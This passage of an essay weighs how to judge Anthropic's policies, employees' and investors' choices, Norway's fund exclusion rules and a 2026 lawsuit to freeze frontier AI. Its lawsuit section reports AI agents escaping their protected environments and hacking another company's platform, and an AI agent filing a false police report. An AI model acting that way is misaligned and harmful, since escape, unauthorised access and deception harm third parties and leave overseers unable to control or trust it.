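Kagan also pointed out that rules have results only through what people do with them, such as teaching, accepting, mocking or breaking them. Anyone who praises or condemns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy should therefore say which use of it they mean. The policy may have done a lot of good as a document for rivals to copy. It did worse as a promise to outsiders, since Anthropic withdrew the part they most relied on. Few outsiders can tell how well it worked as a rule for the company's own managers.

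The broader a lab's policy is, the closer judging it comes to judging whether the lab should exist. "Wait a month before each release" is plainly a matter of conduct. "Stay at the frontier whatever our rivals do" commits the lab to most of what its critics object to, and "be a frontier lab" describes what they want it to stop doing. No obvious line divides narrow policies from broad ones, so the two judgments can't be fully separated, though separating them still works well for narrow decisions.

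### What Hubinger asked for

Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic looks for mistakes the company may be making about safety, once asked LessWrong users what Anthropic should be doing differently. He wrote that they were welcome to reply "Anthropic should just shut down", but that he had heard this before and it would not be very useful to him.

Users answered the request with specific changes they wanted Anthropic to make, such as clarifying what it had promised about pushing the frontier, appointing more independent trustees, and giving outside evaluators more access to its models. The request also brought out information that a demand for Anthropic to close would not have. One user asked what had happened to a program in which Anthropic matched employees' donations of shares three to one, and others explained that the company still honored it for people who had joined before about the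 middle of 2024 but offered newer employees one to one.

The request also suited Hubinger, who can't close the company and can make better use of advice that assumes it will continue. But every suggestion on a list made this way keeps the company going. The argument for closing isn't wrong just because Hubinger had heard it before, and people who read only the other answers won't find out how good it is. He also said he probably wouldn't reply, to avoid revealing anything private, so critics couldn't easily learn whether their advice had changed anything.

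He could have invited the argument for closing in a form his team could use, for example by asking what evidence should persuade Anthropic to stop, who should look for it, and whom they should tell if they found it. An employee can work on these questions, and the answers would matter both to people who want the company to close and to people who only want it to be able to close.

One reply showed how hard it is to discuss Anthropic's conduct without discussing whether it should exist. The user wanted Anthropic to do better alignment research, talk about the danger as if it believed in it, lobby for regulation, and not push the frontier. The user admitted that the last demand basically meant Anthropic should stop making money and therefore stop existing. The user also proposed a milder version, in which Anthropic would justify its existence by earning each push of the frontier with substantial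 progress on the other three demands.

This test is too strict for judging whether Anthropic should exist. If one push does 3 points of harm and comes with 1 point of progress, and the next does 1 point of harm and comes with 5 points of progress, the company is 2 points ahead, even though the first push fails the test. The test is also wrong for judging a single release, because it counts safety research that Anthropic has already published, which will stay published whether or not the company releases another model. If the release would do more harm than good, the earlier research is no reason to go ahead with it.

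The proposal makes more sense as a policy. A lab that plans to make up for a release with safety work afterwards can keep putting the work off, like Professor Procrastinate with his review. Requiring the work first removes that temptation and gives outsiders something to check before each release. But it is hard to decide what counts as substantial progress, and if Anthropic made that decision itself, it would probably conclude that it had made enough whenever it had a model ready to release.

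The proposal would also require more of Anthropic than the Responsible Scaling Policy ever did, because the user wanted the company to leave the world better prepared each time it made AI more powerful.

Another argument in the thread was that Anthropic need not push the frontier, because a model 25% worse than the best might be almost as profitable. If the company could not survive that way, its closing would probably be a good thing. The 25% was a guess, and the users who moved their subscriptions to Claude 3 for a modest improvement are some evidence against it. But the founding argument does tend to omit the option of staying a little behind and accepting lower revenue.

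### Taking a job

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 to help decide what character Claude should have. He explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. He believes frontier companies can do some things that others can't, such as conducting safety research on the newest models and showing the public how they misbehave, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that anyone imagining this should also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is less sure of his view than he would like to be, and he is wary of any argument for Anthropic that depends on it crippling its business to do good.

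But Carlsmith did not treat this as decisive for taking the job. He accepts that, as a first guess, someone who joins a harmful institution will add to the harm. A particular job can still do enough good to outweigh the damage the institution does through that one employee. In the notation above, a single employee of a large company has a small *g*, and someone who helps shape the character of a model that millions of people use may have a large *D*. So even if Carlsmith is wrong about Anthropic, he could be right to work there.

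McMahan discusses a soldier in an unjust war who secretly steers his own side toward less important targets. He thinks the soldier in effect fights for the other side, perhaps only if he helps it more by staying than by refusing to fight. An employee who makes Claude better behaved also lets Anthropic sell it to more people, so the employee is less like this soldier than like McMahan's medic, who heals soldiers knowing they will return to the fighting. McMahan thinks the medic acts permissibly, most plausibly because the healing contributes too remotely to the war. Work on a product that customers pay for contributes more directly to the company, so an employee who thinks the company is harmful needs to be fairly confident about the good the job does.

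Carlsmith has serious concerns about his employer. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and he believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He writes that in "a wiser, more prudent, and more coordinated world", no company would be allowed to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

Carlsmith denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down by itself. Someone might argue that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every lab to follow, which would be to stop. He answers that some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's decision would not determine theirs. He does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out anyway, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

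One reader thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and complained that he had ignored the option of campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith just disagreed about how strong the arguments were. The complaint about the missing option has some merit. Carlsmith assessed Anthropic with unusual frankness, but he wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking about that. Readers therefore can't check the comparison his decision mostly depended on.

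An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 described a different safeguard: written personal commitments about when to quit, some made before joining and others as issues arose. The reasons to quit included a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count a salary or the prospect of giving away valuable shares as reasons to stay.

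Such a list can keep people from gradually accepting things they would once have refused. But another user asked why the 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy didn't cross a line, and what would cross one if the company could change the policy whenever it became too burdensome. This was a good question, because if employees tie their limits to a document their employer can rewrite, the employer can change those limits too. A list that named specific acts, such as training a certain kind of model without certain protections, would not have this weakness.

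### Investing

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given a lot of money to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. People often ask him why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it. His policy is roughly to invest and spend the proceeds on safety. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had refused, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He also expects safety work to need money most if AI advances quickly, which is when AI investments tend to do best and leave him more to give away.

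If he is right about the venture capitalists, his investment barely made Anthropic larger, and *g* is close to zero. But he also thinks the founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy, and that investors who shared their aims may have helped them recruit. So his money may have changed what kind of company Anthropic became, even if it didn't change how much the company raised. That could count in his favor, since a company with ordinary investors might have faced more pressure to sell its first chatbot in 2022.

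Wei Dai, another longtime participant in debates about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He wanted to avoid signaling approval of its plans and getting personally involved in something he thought increased the risk. He also worried about becoming biased in its favor. These reasons do not depend on whether Anthropic could replace his money, which it presumably could. Tallinn had also hesitated over the signal, but he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

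Tallinn concedes that his critics have a fair point under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If every worried investor thinks the lab will get the money anyway, each may be right, and together they may still fund a lab that none of them wanted. Dai doubts that the theory helps here, because people differ so much in values and risk tolerance that hardly anyone's reasoning matches anyone else's. The practical point doesn't depend on the theory, since Tallinn and his fellow investor Dustin Moskovitz could have called each other to coordinate their decisions.

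### Products and conduct

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue in thousands of companies, has had to write rules for judgments like these. It has had separate criteria for what a company makes and how it behaves. Under the product criteria, it excludes companies that make tobacco or certain weapons, including nuclear weapons, and those that rely heavily on coal. Under the conduct criteria, it can exclude a company that poses an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption or other grave wrongs.

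The two sets of criteria differ in whether a company can be readmitted by improving its conduct. The fund excluded Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers and readmitted it in 2019. A cigarette maker can't get back in by treating its workers well, because the fund objects to its product.

The product criteria resemble a verdict on whether a kind of business should exist, and the conduct criteria resemble a judgment of how a business behaves. But Norway can exclude a company without saying that it should close. By excluding the company, Norway declines to profit from it, as Dai declined to profit from Anthropic, and an investor can do this while believing that someone else will buy the shares.

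Frontier AI has not been one of the excluded products. Adding it would require arguing that, like tobacco, it is dangerous in normal use however responsibly the company behaves. Someone who objected to a particular lab's recklessness would instead use the conduct criteria, and would have to accept that the lab could improve and return.

In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules, so going into 2026 the fund could not apply its existing criteria to new cases. The government worried that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. A fund that tries to own a slice of the whole market can easily drop a tobacco company, but it can't drop several of the largest companies and still track the market. Decisions that entrench a company therefore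 also make it harder to discipline, because once it is big enough, some of the people who might have disciplined it can no longer easily do without it.

### Asking a court to stop

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. No court had ruled on the claims by the next day, when Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

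The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny reports that the practices they object to include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits are therefore asking the court to judge something broader than a single decision but narrower than whether the company should exist. If they won, Anthropic could presumably keep selling the models it had already released, but it would have to stop the work its critics most oppose.

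Much of the plaintiffs' evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is about conduct. They describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their supposedly protected environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and they say OpenAI discovered this only days later. They also cite a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

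These incidents by themselves support an order to supervise agents better. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs also need to show that better supervision would not be enough. They argue that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems, and that the companies know it. Someone would have to make the same argument to put frontier AI on Norway's list of excluded products, and it is much harder to prove than any single failure.

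The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A court can hardly ignore what a chief executive says about his own product. But if frank warnings help shut down a company, executives will give fewer of them, and the public will know less about the danger. A person could want the suit to succeed and still see this as a drawback of using them to win.

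The suit names five companies, which partly addresses the usual objection that if one lab stops, another will take its place. Swenson quotes the plaintiffs as writing that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. But a California court's order would not bind developers in China or American companies that the nonprofits did not sue. Someone who shares Carlsmith's wish for a world without such companies might therefore prefer a treaty, and might even oppose the suit if they thought the remaining developers would be more reckless.

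The judge does not have to decide whether the world is better off with Anthropic, because a company's overall effect on the world does not determine whether it broke the law.
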